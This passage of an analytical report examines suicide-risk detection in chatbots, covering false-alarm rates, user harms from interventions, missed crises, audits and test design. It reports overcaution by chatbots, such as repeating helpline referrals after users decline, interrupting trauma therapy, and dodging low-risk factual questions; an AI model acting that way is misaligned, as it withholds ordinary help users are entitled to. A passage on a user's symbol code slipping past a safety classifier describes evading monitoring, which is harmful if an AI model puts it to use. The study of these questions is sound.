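So far, the target has mostly been a thought or intention that someone has put into words. Death by suicide is several hundred times rarer. Fanshawe and Fazel cite a figure of around 800,000 suicides worldwide each year, or about 10 per 100,000 people. That figure is several years old, and the rate has since declined a little. At 9 per 100,000 a year, 800 million people would have about 1,400 suicides a week, compared with the 1.2 million users who OpenAI estimates write explicitly about suicidal plans or intent.

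Even if all of those 1,400 people had written such a message that week, and the detector had found all 1.2 million writers without one false alarm, only about one flag in 860 would precede a death in the same week, so the PPV for death could not exceed 0.12%. This figure is illustrative, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and much else. The ceiling would be higher over a longer period if the same people wrote such messages every week. With about 72,000 deaths a year among a fixed group of 1.2 million, the yearly ceiling would be 6%. If the group changed completely each week, it would stay at about 0.12%.

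Most alarms are still false when the warning sign is strong. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 review, describes a study that asked more than 80,000 people how often they had recently thought of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, and followed them for four years. Those who had such thoughts almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who never did. That meant 10 deaths per 3,000 people instead of 1, so about 99.7% of the people with almost daily thoughts did not die by suicide in those four years.

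Most alarms are still false when screening is limited to psychiatric patients, whose risk is much higher. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) recount in *Pokorny's complaint* how the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny assessed 4,800 men on their first admission to a veterans' hospital in Houston and judged 803 of them to be at high risk. Within five years, 30 of those 803 men (3.7%) had died by suicide. Three decades later, researchers used detailed US Army records and machine learning to identify the riskiest 5% of soldiers leaving psychiatric hospitals. In the following year, 1.3% of that group died by suicide.

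## What a false alarm costs the user

A filter running on ChatGPT would raise about 6.4 million false alarms a week if it had the error rates measured on Verily's own messages. The harm would depend on how OpenAI responded to the alarms and which users were flagged.

Some people who trigger a false alarm are in no distress and are plotting a thriller, researching a dissertation or making a bad joke. Others are grieving, frightened or miserable, but in no danger of killing themselves. Still others were once in danger and are now talking about that time. A helpline number is mildly puzzling to the novelist and may be welcome to the griever, but it can hinder someone working through an old trauma.

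### When the user is distressed but safe

Many people who take a crisis to a chatbot are probably distressed but not in danger. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used AI during what they considered a mental health crisis. Only four described turning to it while actively suicidal. More had trouble with someone close to them (40%), had a condition that was getting worse (28%), or felt generally overwhelmed (25%).

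If the detector's target is an intention to die, flags on most of these people would be false alarms. Yet offering them a helpline would hardly be a mistake, since people who are distressed but not suicidal can also call lines such as 988. When a response only offers help, it makes more sense to count anyone who might want the offer as a true case. Suppose, for example, that half of the 6.4 million false alarms fell on people in real distress. About 58% of all flags would then reach someone who might want a helpline, although only 16% would reach someone in crisis.

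The argument holds only if the chatbot makes the offer and otherwise continues the conversation as before. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents got frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to bed. The argument also fails for stronger responses, such as messaging a relative. If the user is sad but safe, that message is a false alarm, and it may well do more damage than a message about a novelist, who can show the relative the manuscript. The same flag can therefore justify showing a banner but be a false alarm if it triggers an alert, so a company that uses both needs a separate false-alarm rate for each.

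### From a banner to a police visit

A banner burdens the user least, taking a few seconds to read and reminding them that software is monitoring the conversation. In Ash, the mental health chatbot, the classifier works independently of the model that generates the replies, so a banner may appear during a sensible discussion of a suicidal period years ago. Users who are flagged week after week will probably stop reading the banner, and could then miss it if they ever needed it.

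A scripted reply is worse for the user because it replaces an answer. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how long chatbots keep recommending outside help to someone who doesn't want it. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots, turned down their recommendations up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. In 27% of the 2,550 conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth refusal. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did so almost every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal.

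All of these conversations began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, so none was a false alarm about whether the user had them. But a third began with only a passive wish to be dead, which many people have without being in danger. In those conversations, the chatbots kept up their recommendations through an average of 3.0 refusals, compared with 4.3 when the user announced an intention to act. Their persistence depended far more on which chatbot it was than on the severity of the disclosure. In 40% of the conversations that began with a passive wish, the chatbots returned to the recommendation even after the user had changed the subject to castles.

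Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about what was keeping the user from seeking it. The answer might have revealed that the user was safe or already had a therapist. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the instructions that companies add in their apps, so the apps may behave differently. The researchers think that dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify.

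When the system switches models mid-conversation, the user avoids a scripted reply but gets answers in a different tone. When OpenAI introduced its distress routing in September 2025, paying subscribers filled Reddit threads with complaints. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who wrote of "silent overrides, secret safety routers". The Decoder reported one user's tests, which suggested that harmless emotional or personal prompts often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's own persona.

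Whether those switches were false alarms depends on which of OpenAI's descriptions of routing one uses. The company first presented it as a safeguard for acute distress, but Turley's statement described it as applying to "sensitive and emotional topics", which include many ordinary personal conversations. By the second description, most of the switches were correct. Much of the anger was about how broad that description was and about the lack of notice.

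Abrupt changes of this kind can hurt people who are attached to a chatbot. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes how users of Replika, a companion app, reported feelings of loss and betrayal after an update changed its behavior. That change was lasting, and about 37% of the users studied had called their Replika a partner. A single rerouted message in ChatGPT is presumably much milder, although the difference may be smaller for someone who talks to it every night.

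Human review intrudes on users' privacy even when the reviewer gets the answer right. A reviewer who dismisses a false alarm spares a family some worry, but has by then read a stranger's conversation. If reviewers checked every flag in the Verily illustration, this would happen to millions of people a week. Most of them might never find out, but some would mind a great deal if they did.

### Alerts to family, schools and police

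The message that ChatGPT sends to a trusted contact leaves out the transcript. This protects the user's privacy, but the contact cannot see that the alarming passage came from a book chapter. OpenAI concedes that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". The contact has to ask, and the user has to explain, possibly discussing a subject they had chosen to keep private.

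Many people go to a chatbot to avoid the people who would receive such a message. A third of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents feared that others would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to be a burden. One had no support except the boyfriend who was causing the problem. Another was in distress over being LGBTQ+, had not come out to family or friends, and lived in a homophobic area. An alert to the wrong person could have seriously harmed that respondent, whether or not they were suicidal. Trusted Contact reduces this risk by letting adults choose the recipient, though they may later be in conflict with the person they chose. Teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's have less choice.

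American schools have several years' experience with software that alerts adults. One company, Gaggle, scans what students write and store in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other trouble, and its staff check flags before passing them on. In August 2025 the Associated Press published an analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district had received more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, and homework had set off more than 200. The PPV was therefore a little over a third, even after human review. These figures show how much ordinary schoolwork can get past a reviewer, but they don't measure how well Gaggle detects suicidal students, because the alerts covered much more than suicide.

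The Associated Press reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the state's Baker Act, which lets the authorities hold people for a psychiatric examination. That is about one hospitalisation for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in serious danger, but the count doesn't separate them from those who were not. Any who were safe were hospitalised against their will because of a false alarm.

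Police visits are the other coercive outcome. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, so a user would be more likely to encounter them by following the chatbot's advice to call a crisis line. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that American crisis lines may trace a caller's location and send officers to check on the caller if they believe the danger is imminent. Press reports describe such visits ending badly, especially for people from groups that already have reason to fear the police. One woman interviewed for the paper had been asked about her location by 988 and now considered the line of very limited use to her. Some users may therefore see a crisis-line banner as the first step towards a police visit, even though showing it seems to cost the company almost nothing.

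### What users say about interventions

Interviews give some idea of how these interventions feel, but not of how often they do harm. In *It just happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Coxon and Torous (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used generative AI for their mental health. They recruited volunteers online who had each had at least three conversations of 20 minutes or more on the subject, according to PsyPost's *Generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT can act as an emotional sanctuary*. Siddals and colleagues found that most reported a positive effect on their lives, but that participants wanted a better approach to safety guardrails. Some had found the guardrails "arbitrary" or felt that they had to "fight with AI to get empathy", as quoted in Ni and Yang's *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025). Those chatbots have since been replaced, so the study is mainly of historical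 interest.

Ni and Yang coined the term Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm for psychological injury caused when safety rules cut off a conversation without warning. They argue by analogy with psychotherapy, where a therapist who suddenly stops treating someone may harm them. Their paper is a viewpoint with no new data, so it offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't establish how often the harm occurs.

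Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. They asked about refusals in general, including refusals to write an angry letter or play a romantic partner, so only some of the responses concern suicide. One man had remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and no longer knew what "they" would do with what he had said. A woman said she felt ashamed the first time a guardrail stopped her. She came to prefer blunt refusals to gentle ones because the blunt ones at least made it clear that she had tripped a rule.

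The survey results were milder. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated the effect of the refusals they were shown at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The scenarios came mostly from complaints on Reddit and in the news, which if anything should have lowered the scores. Participants also expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones. One man who had been furious with ChatGPT later decided it had been right to tell him to get help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and thought this had made the advice easier to accept.

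In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 79% of respondents were satisfied with the conversation they remembered best. Respondents had volunteered through a mental health charity's website and many used AI regularly, so the sample probably didn't include people whom a chatbot had driven away. Together, the studies show that some users feel shamed, dismissed or watched, but they don't measure how common this is among flagged users.

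### Old danger treated as new

The harm to people who talk about past danger is easiest to see in therapy. Prolonged Exposure is a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the patient retells a traumatic memory, often in the present tense, and stays with the distress until it eases. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 250 moments from simulated sessions and used three other models to judge their replies. The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during the exercise. Only two of these came from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

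In another 49 cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mistook the client's memory for a present emergency. It told one client who was recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene. Such a reply is useless as safety advice, and it interrupts the memory, which reinforces the avoidance the therapist is trying to undo. The hostage reply is wrong by any standard, but the counts are rough because the judges agreed only moderately about when crisis resources were appropriate.

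Few people will do exposure therapy with a general-purpose chatbot, but many more will tell one about a suicide attempt they survived ten years ago. There is some reason for a detector to count such a history, but it doesn't mean the user needs a crisis line that evening. Someone who describes their recovery and gets a hotline number in reply may reasonably conclude that the chatbot misunderstood them.

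### Answers that are too cautious

A chatbot can also raise a false alarm without showing a banner or alert, by treating a factual question as a sign of crisis. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, measured this with 30 questions about suicide. Clinicians rated how likely it was that answering each question could help someone act on suicidal thoughts (Euronews, 2025). They rated asking which state has the highest suicide rate as low risk, and asking how to make sure of dying by firearm as high risk, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*. In October 2024, the team put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and counted how often the chatbots answered directly.

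ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question directly, and none of the three chatbots answered any of the very-high-risk ones. They hardly distinguished between the levels of risk in between. Gemini was the least likely to answer directly, with odds about a tenth of ChatGPT's, according to HealthDay (2025). Those models are long out of date, but *Beyond Simulations* put the same questions to Ash and six newer general-purpose models. The table gives the share of direct answers for the four lower levels of risk.

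| Risk of the question | Ash | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5% | 100% | 36% | 53% | 63% |
| Low | 27% | 89–93% | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Medium | 18% | 62–69% | 16% | 13% | 19% |
| High | 0% | 34–79% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

If a user asks how many Americans die by suicide each year, Ash might ask what prompted the question. A student with an essay due would find this tiresome. But Ash is a mental health app, so a user who asks this is more likely to be in trouble than one who asks ChatGPT, and it makes more sense for Ash to reply with a question.

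Ash answered the very-low-risk questions directly less often than the low-risk or medium-risk ones. This is harder to defend, because a system that adjusts its caution to the danger would do the reverse. The very-low-risk group seems to contain only four questions, though, so one odd result could explain the pattern. Most of the study's authors work for Ash's maker, but they acknowledge that its low scores could reflect indiscriminate avoidance as easily as good judgment. The GPT-5 models had the opposite fault, since they also answered many high-risk questions directly.

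Outright refusals of harmless requests are now rare, at least in tests. In Anthropic's single-message tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. This measure is less strict than RAND's. A reply that asks the student how she is feeling, or answers her question after three paragraphs of concern, would not count as a refusal. The refusal rate also excludes Claude's banner, which a novelist may still see after getting all the help she asked for.

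Over-caution is more serious when a chatbot gives advice about someone's care. The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study in which GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran in a set of cases, regardless of how acute the risk was. Following that advice would get everyone who needed hospital care admitted, but it would also cause many unnecessary admissions.

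### Does asking about suicide do harm?

Defenders of intervention often reply that asking people about suicide has not been found to hurt them, and the evidence for this is fairly good. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked. A 2018 meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues found small reductions in suicidal thoughts among research participants exposed to questions and other material about suicide.

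These reviews address the fear that asking about suicide might plant the idea. They are relevant to a chatbot that asks a worried-sounding user whether they are thinking of killing themselves, although the people in the studies had mostly agreed to take part in research and were usually answering a person or a questionnaire. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, 73% of the first replies included a question about the user's safety, and there is little reason to think such a question does harm.

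The research on asking people about suicide applies less well to a banner or a scripted referral, because neither asks a question that would let the user correct a mistake. It doesn't cover alerts to relatives at all. The reviews looked mainly at suicidal thoughts and distress after a question, whereas the likely harms of an alert are a breach of trust, a family row and, in the worst case, a forced examination. A company therefore can't use this research to defend its alerts.

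### Users who learn to keep quiet

People who expect drastic consequences often hide suicidal thoughts from therapists too. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients who had hidden such thoughts why they did it. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being put in hospital against their will. Shame was the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or better controlled. Because the study included only clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts, it can't show how common concealment is.

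A psychologist whom Tang and colleagues interviewed had seen the same reaction after she intervened. Clients sometimes stopped confiding in her in case she called the police again. She could usually hope to repair the relationship over later sessions, but she doubted that an AI could. Chatbot users can also leave. One user in the study took the conversation to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, and a detector at OpenAI cannot flag what someone types into a Google product.

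False alarms can lower a detector's sensitivity because users may learn from them to keep quiet in a crisis. In an invented example, 0.15% of users are in crisis in a given week, all of them write about it, and the detector flags 90% of them. If a fifth of them have learned from earlier interventions to keep quiet, the detector will still flag 90% of those who write, but only 72% of everyone in crisis. With a specificity of 99.9%, the PPV would also fall from about 57% to 52%, because there would be fewer true alarms while novelists set off as many false ones as before.

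The company would have trouble noticing that these users had stopped disclosing crises. Sensitivity measured on labelled conversations would still be 90%, because users who say nothing leave no text to label. Measured prevalence would fall from 0.15% to 0.12%, which might look like an improvement in users' mental health. The effect would be even harder to trace because someone the detector wrongly flags this year may not have a real crisis until several years later, when they remember what happened the last time they said something bleak.

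None of these studies measured how many chatbot users go quiet after a false alarm. Partial silence might look like the code one Ash user worked out, in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the symbols later appeared on their own, the safety classifier missed them, but the model in the conversation could still interpret them and offered crisis resources. *Beyond Simulations* does not say why the user invented the code, and the reason may have had nothing to do with avoiding detection. Anyone who did want to avoid detection could use a similar code and start a new conversation each time, so that the model would not have the explanation of the symbols.

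Tang and colleagues interviewed users and professionals, and both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a sensitive conversation begins, much as therapists tell new patients when they would have to break confidentiality. Trusted Contact's opt-in and advance warning partly meet this request. Clear rules might reassure people who think any dark remark will bring the police, but someone determined to avoid an alert would also learn what to leave out.

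## Missed crises and how they are counted

Missed crises are hardest to find when users have learned to keep quiet, because nothing they write reveals the crisis. A detector can also miss people who only hint at what they mean, or whose danger becomes clear only over a long conversation. Even when a chatbot flags a crisis, it may not tell the user where to get help. This doesn't count as a missed crisis, because sensitivity depends only on whether the system flags the case, but the user is no better off. A better classifier might catch more of the hints, but it wouldn't help users who stay silent or those who aren't told where to get help.

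### Silence, hints and long conversations

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had been acting as a therapist called Harry.

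Her therapist missed the crisis because she never mentioned it there. She did tell ChatGPT, which recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. A test that checks only for recognition and a helpline number would count that exchange as a success. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. One case can't establish that, but it does show that someone can tell a chatbot about a crisis they never mention to a therapist. The reverse must happen too, and no classifier will detect a crisis in someone who discusses it only with a therapist and uses ChatGPT for unrelated tasks.

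Users often hint at a crisis while asking for help with a task. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 chatbot versions and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models did much better than older ones when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Most were too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Some replies urged the user to seek support but still supplied the material. A request for a story about a suicide can look the same whether it comes from a novelist or from someone in danger. A classifier that ignores such requests will miss the person in danger, while flagging them all will raise false alarms on novelists.

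Long conversations are harder to study. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The lead authors work for Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and a checklist of what a good reply should contain, and three language models marked the replies. The models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria when the user sent a single message and 68.5% when the user sent several, nearly always three.

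The longer scenarios may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that models get worse as a conversation goes on. Rein and colleagues tried to find out by asking clinicians to rate the safety of each reply in turn, but discarded the ratings because the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of about 0.03). The researchers also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one small Google model fail. The model made a serious error in 18 of them, most often by going along with the user during a crisis. Because the testers applied sustained pressure, these results don't show how often such errors happen with ordinary users.

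### Recognised but not referred

Most current models recognise a crisis when someone discloses one. The median model in DistressBench met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising distress, although one old model, Llama 4 Maverick, met only 20%. The models did worse at directing people to help. In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it missed at least one step the clinicians wanted for connecting the person with resources, such as naming a particular crisis service. This rate was 15.9% for the highest-scoring model and 69.6% for the lowest-scoring one.

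Most conversations with a missing step still included a referral. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them and found that the model had encouraged the user to contact some human help in 94.5% and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. Only 5.5% contained no such advice. Since 35.3% of recognised crises had a missing step, roughly one in fifty (about 2%) went without any referral. This is a much milder result than Nix (2026) suggested in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, an article for TIME, which summarised the finding as chatbots that "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

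Some of the other missing steps are debatable. The researchers graded only the last reply because it is the one the user is left with. In about a fifth of the longer conversations they examined, the model had referred the user to help earlier and did not repeat the referral at the end. A user who has already been told about 988 may be glad not to hear about it again. It is harder to excuse the 8% of the 200 conversations in which the researchers judged that the model offered nothing adequate to the danger the user had expressed.

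When Rein and colleagues showed a model its own reply beside one that included the missing step, without pointing out the difference, the model usually preferred its own. On resources, 39% of the explanations explicitly argued that omitting the step was right. Yet the models could nearly always identify the reply that met a criterion once they had read the criterion. The omissions may therefore reflect the models' standard for a good reply more than their ability to write one, though the researchers could not say which standard is clinically correct.

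Claude Fable 5 ended 7.5% of its conversations with an empty message, apparently because a filter had blocked the text. The filter blocked only 0.8% of replies about suicidal thoughts or plans, but 34% of replies when the user's distress was escalating. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it. The newer Fable 5.1 returned an empty message only 1.7% of the time. A test that rewards refusal would have counted all these empty messages as safe.

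### Why misses are hard to count

To calculate sensitivity, a company needs to know how many true cases it flagged and how many it missed. It can learn the first number by reading the conversations it flagged. The missed cases are among the conversations it did not flag, which normally nobody reads.

Reading a small sample of unflagged conversations would reveal little about how many crises a detector misses. Suppose 0.15% of 800 million ChatGPT users are in crisis in a given week and a detector catches 90% of them. It would miss 120,000 people, or about one in 6,700 unflagged users. An employee who read that week's conversations from a thousand unflagged users would most likely find no missed crises, and might conclude that the detector never misses any.

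Cancer screening programmes can count many of the cases they miss. When a woman with a clear mammogram develops breast cancer before her next appointment, she usually goes to a hospital, and a registry records the cancer. There is no such record when someone is suicidal for a week and the crisis passes. Missed crises become public through deaths, lawsuits and journalism, so the known cases are a tiny and unrepresentative share of the total. Even Rottenberg's conversations were found only because a friend thought to look at her laptop.

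### The Ash audit

The most thorough attempt so far to find missed crises in real conversations is *Beyond Simulations*, an audit of the mental health chatbot Ash. Ash's conversational model can give crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier triggers a banner. The paper reports how both performed on 20,000 conversations drawn at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, employs four of the paper's six authors, including the lead author.

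The auditors had a language model judge each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation and the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. In September 2025, one positive verdict out of four was enough to flag a conversation. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the auditors required three positive verdicts.

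| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for the psychologists to read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| True cases that the classifier had missed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, given crisis resources by the model | 42 | 35 | 77 |
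| Given none | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier therefore missed 80 true cases, and the conversational model gave 77 of those users crisis resources anyway. The other three conversations concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. One user typed an ambiguous abbreviation just as the conversation ended. Another promised Ash that they would contact someone, but Ash gave no helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning resources. That user had received resources a week earlier and received them again three days later.

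This is parallel testing again, and here it made a large difference. On its own, the classifier seems to miss a fair number of cases. The psychologists did not read the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier had flagged, so nobody knows how many were real. If all were, the classifier caught 456 of the 536 true cases the judge had found, or 85%. If some were false alarms, it caught a smaller share.

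The paper gives the failure rate of the two safeguards together as 0.38%, which is 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. The psychologists found that 264 of those 800 involved neither suicidal thoughts nor self-harm, so they could not be missed crises. The failure rate among true cases is between 0.56% (3 of 536) and 3.75% (3 of 80), depending again on how many of the 456 were real. Both rates are low, but the upper one is ten times the published figure.

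All of this relies on the judge, which might also have missed cases. The auditors therefore had clinicians read another 600 conversations, drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing whether the judge or the classifier had flagged them. The clinicians found 6 true cases. The judge had flagged all 6, and the conversational model had given crisis resources in each.

The judge's perfect score doesn't apply to the classifier that runs in the app, because the judge was a separate tool used by the auditors. The random sample suggests that the classifier caught well under 85% of true cases. If 1% of conversations are true cases, as in the sample, the 20,000 conversations contained about 200, and the classifier missed 80 of them, or 40%. The 1% is based on only six cases, so the true rate could easily be half that or a good deal higher.

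### What six cases can prove

A fairly poor judge could catch six cases out of six by luck. If its true sensitivity were 54%, it would catch all six about 2.5% of the time (0.54^6), which is why the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity starts at 54%. The other 594 conversations don't narrow the interval, because sensitivity is calculated only from true cases.

The auditors also concluded that at most 0.5% of all conversations contain a crisis for which Ash gives no resources. They used the rule of three, which sets this upper limit at 3 ÷ *n*, here 3 ÷ 600. The rule works because, if a share *p* of conversations are misses, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

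Only 1% of the conversations in the sample were crises, so a miss rate at the bound, 0.5% of all conversations, would mean that Ash missed half of the crises. The same bound would be worthless for ChatGPT. If 0.15% of users are in crisis in a week, a system that missed all of them would have a miss rate of only 0.15% of users, well below 0.5%. Misses as a share of all conversations will be small for any product on which crises are rare, so the share of true crises missed is the figure to ask for.

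The rule of three also gives the number of cases needed for a stronger claim. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 5% of true cases requires 60 true cases, because 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05, and the detector must catch all of them. At a prevalence of 0.15%, finding 60 cases means reviewing about 40,000 randomly chosen users. The table shows how the number of cases needed changes with the claim and the result. The last column is illustrative and uses OpenAI's estimate of prevalence.

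| Claim about sensitivity | Misses found | True cases needed | Users to review at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 0 | 30 | 20,000 |
| Above 95% | 0 | 60 | 40,000 |
| Above 95%, with a two-sided interval like Ash's | 0 | 72 | 48,000 |
| Above 95% | 1 | 93 | 62,000 |

On Ash, where crises are more common, finding the 60 cases would probably take 6,000 conversations, ten times as many as the clinicians read. Reviewing 40,000 ChatGPT users would be more work but still feasible. At five minutes per user, again a guess, it would take one clinician about 3,300 hours, or less than two years. Having three clinicians read everything, to settle disagreements, would triple the hours. Privacy is probably the greater obstacle, since clinicians would read the conversations of about 39,940 people who were not in crisis. Ash's auditors avoided this problem by including only people who had opted in,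 but those people may trust the product more than others do and write to it more openly, which would make a detector look better in the audit than it is.

A company could save effort by having a second model sort the conversations first. In an invented example, this model picks out 1% of users, and that group includes nine tenths of the true cases. More than one in eight of those users would be a true case, so reading about 450 of them would yield 60. The remaining tenth would be scattered among the other 99% of users, at about one in 6,600. If clinicians read 20,000 of those users and found nothing, a tenth of all cases could still be in that group, by the rule of three. The cases the second model misses would also tend to be ones the company's ordinary detector misses, because two models that read the same text are likely to overlook the same hints.

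### What simulated users can show

Testers who simulate users can generate as many true cases as their budget allows. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test developed at Spring Health, a mental health company. One language model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and another language model grades the conversation. The simulated users follow 100 personas, 90 of them at some risk of suicide. With the recommended two conversations per persona, a run produces 180 conversations with at-risk users and costs roughly $220. Finding 180 true cases among ChatGPT's users would mean reviewing about 120,000 people.

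VERA-MH is useful for comparing models before release and finding what they do wrong. The grader works through up to 35 questions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, so a developer can see which step failed. VERA-MH's developers and other researchers ran it on ten general-purpose models. Rein and colleagues report that the models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care. VERA-MH's results also agree with those of DistressBench, which uses different conversations and graders, so the two tests are unlikely to share the same flaw by accident.

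But a simulation can't measure how many crises a product misses in use, because its designers choose what share of personas speak openly, and a detector's sensitivity depends heavily on that share. VERA-MH treats each conversation separately, so it can't test whether a system detects danger that builds over several days. It also grades only the chatbot's text, not banners or human review. Applied to Ash, it would test the conversational model but not the classifier, which missed 80 cases.

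Testers can't fully rely on knowing the truth about each simulated user, which is the supposed advantage of a simulation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 90 conversations from an earlier version of VERA-MH that used ten personas. Their rating of the user's suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and when it didn't, they nearly always rated the risk lower. Their rating of how openly the user spoke matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. This is a serious weakness in a test of missed crises, because a detector is most likely to miss guarded users. The clinicians also rated the users' way of communicating as only somewhat realistic.

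The graders also missed some serious problems. Depending on the language model, they identified 77% to 85% of the ratings for which the clinicians' consensus was a high potential for harm. A developer who fixes everything the grader finds may therefore still leave about a fifth of the serious problems in place.

To make its simulated users talk more like real ones, Transluce used anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic found by scanning their users' chats. This should produce better test cases, but a company still has to review a random sample of real conversations to learn its rate of missed crises.

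Neither method can count people who never write about their danger. To find them, a company would have to link its accounts to death records, then check how many of the people who died had written about their danger to the chatbot and how many it had flagged. There would be many cases, given the earlier estimate of about 1,400 deaths a week among 800 million people. The difficulty would be getting permission to link the records.

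## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed crises

Most detectors give each conversation a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which its system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms. Unless the detector perfectly separates crises from other conversations, the company has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to reach one more person in crisis. Doctors have a rule for a similar choice, which is whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

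### When a response is worth giving

Let *p* be the probability that a user is in crisis, *B* the good that a response does for someone who is, and *C* the harm it does to someone who isn't. The response gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is worth giving if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The threshold is 50% if a false alarm does as much harm as a true flag does good, and 1% if a true flag does 99 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Missed crises need no separate term because the harm of missing one is the loss of *B*, the good a true flag would have done.

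The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this rule in 1975. Nobody can say exactly what a helpline banner is worth, but we can apply the rule if we know just the ratio of *C* to *B*. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, get that ratio by asking how many biopsies a urologist would do to find one aggressive prostate cancer. An answer of ten means accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, which is a threshold of 10%. Their hypothetical urologist could accept thresholds from 5% to 20%, and ruled out lower ones partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection.

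Suppose a chatbot company is willing to show a helpline number to 100 users to reach one in crisis. Its threshold for showing the number is then a 1% chance that the user is in crisis. If it is willing to alert only ten families to reach three users in crisis, its threshold for alerting a family is 30%. These figures are hypothetical, but the gap between the two thresholds is realistic.

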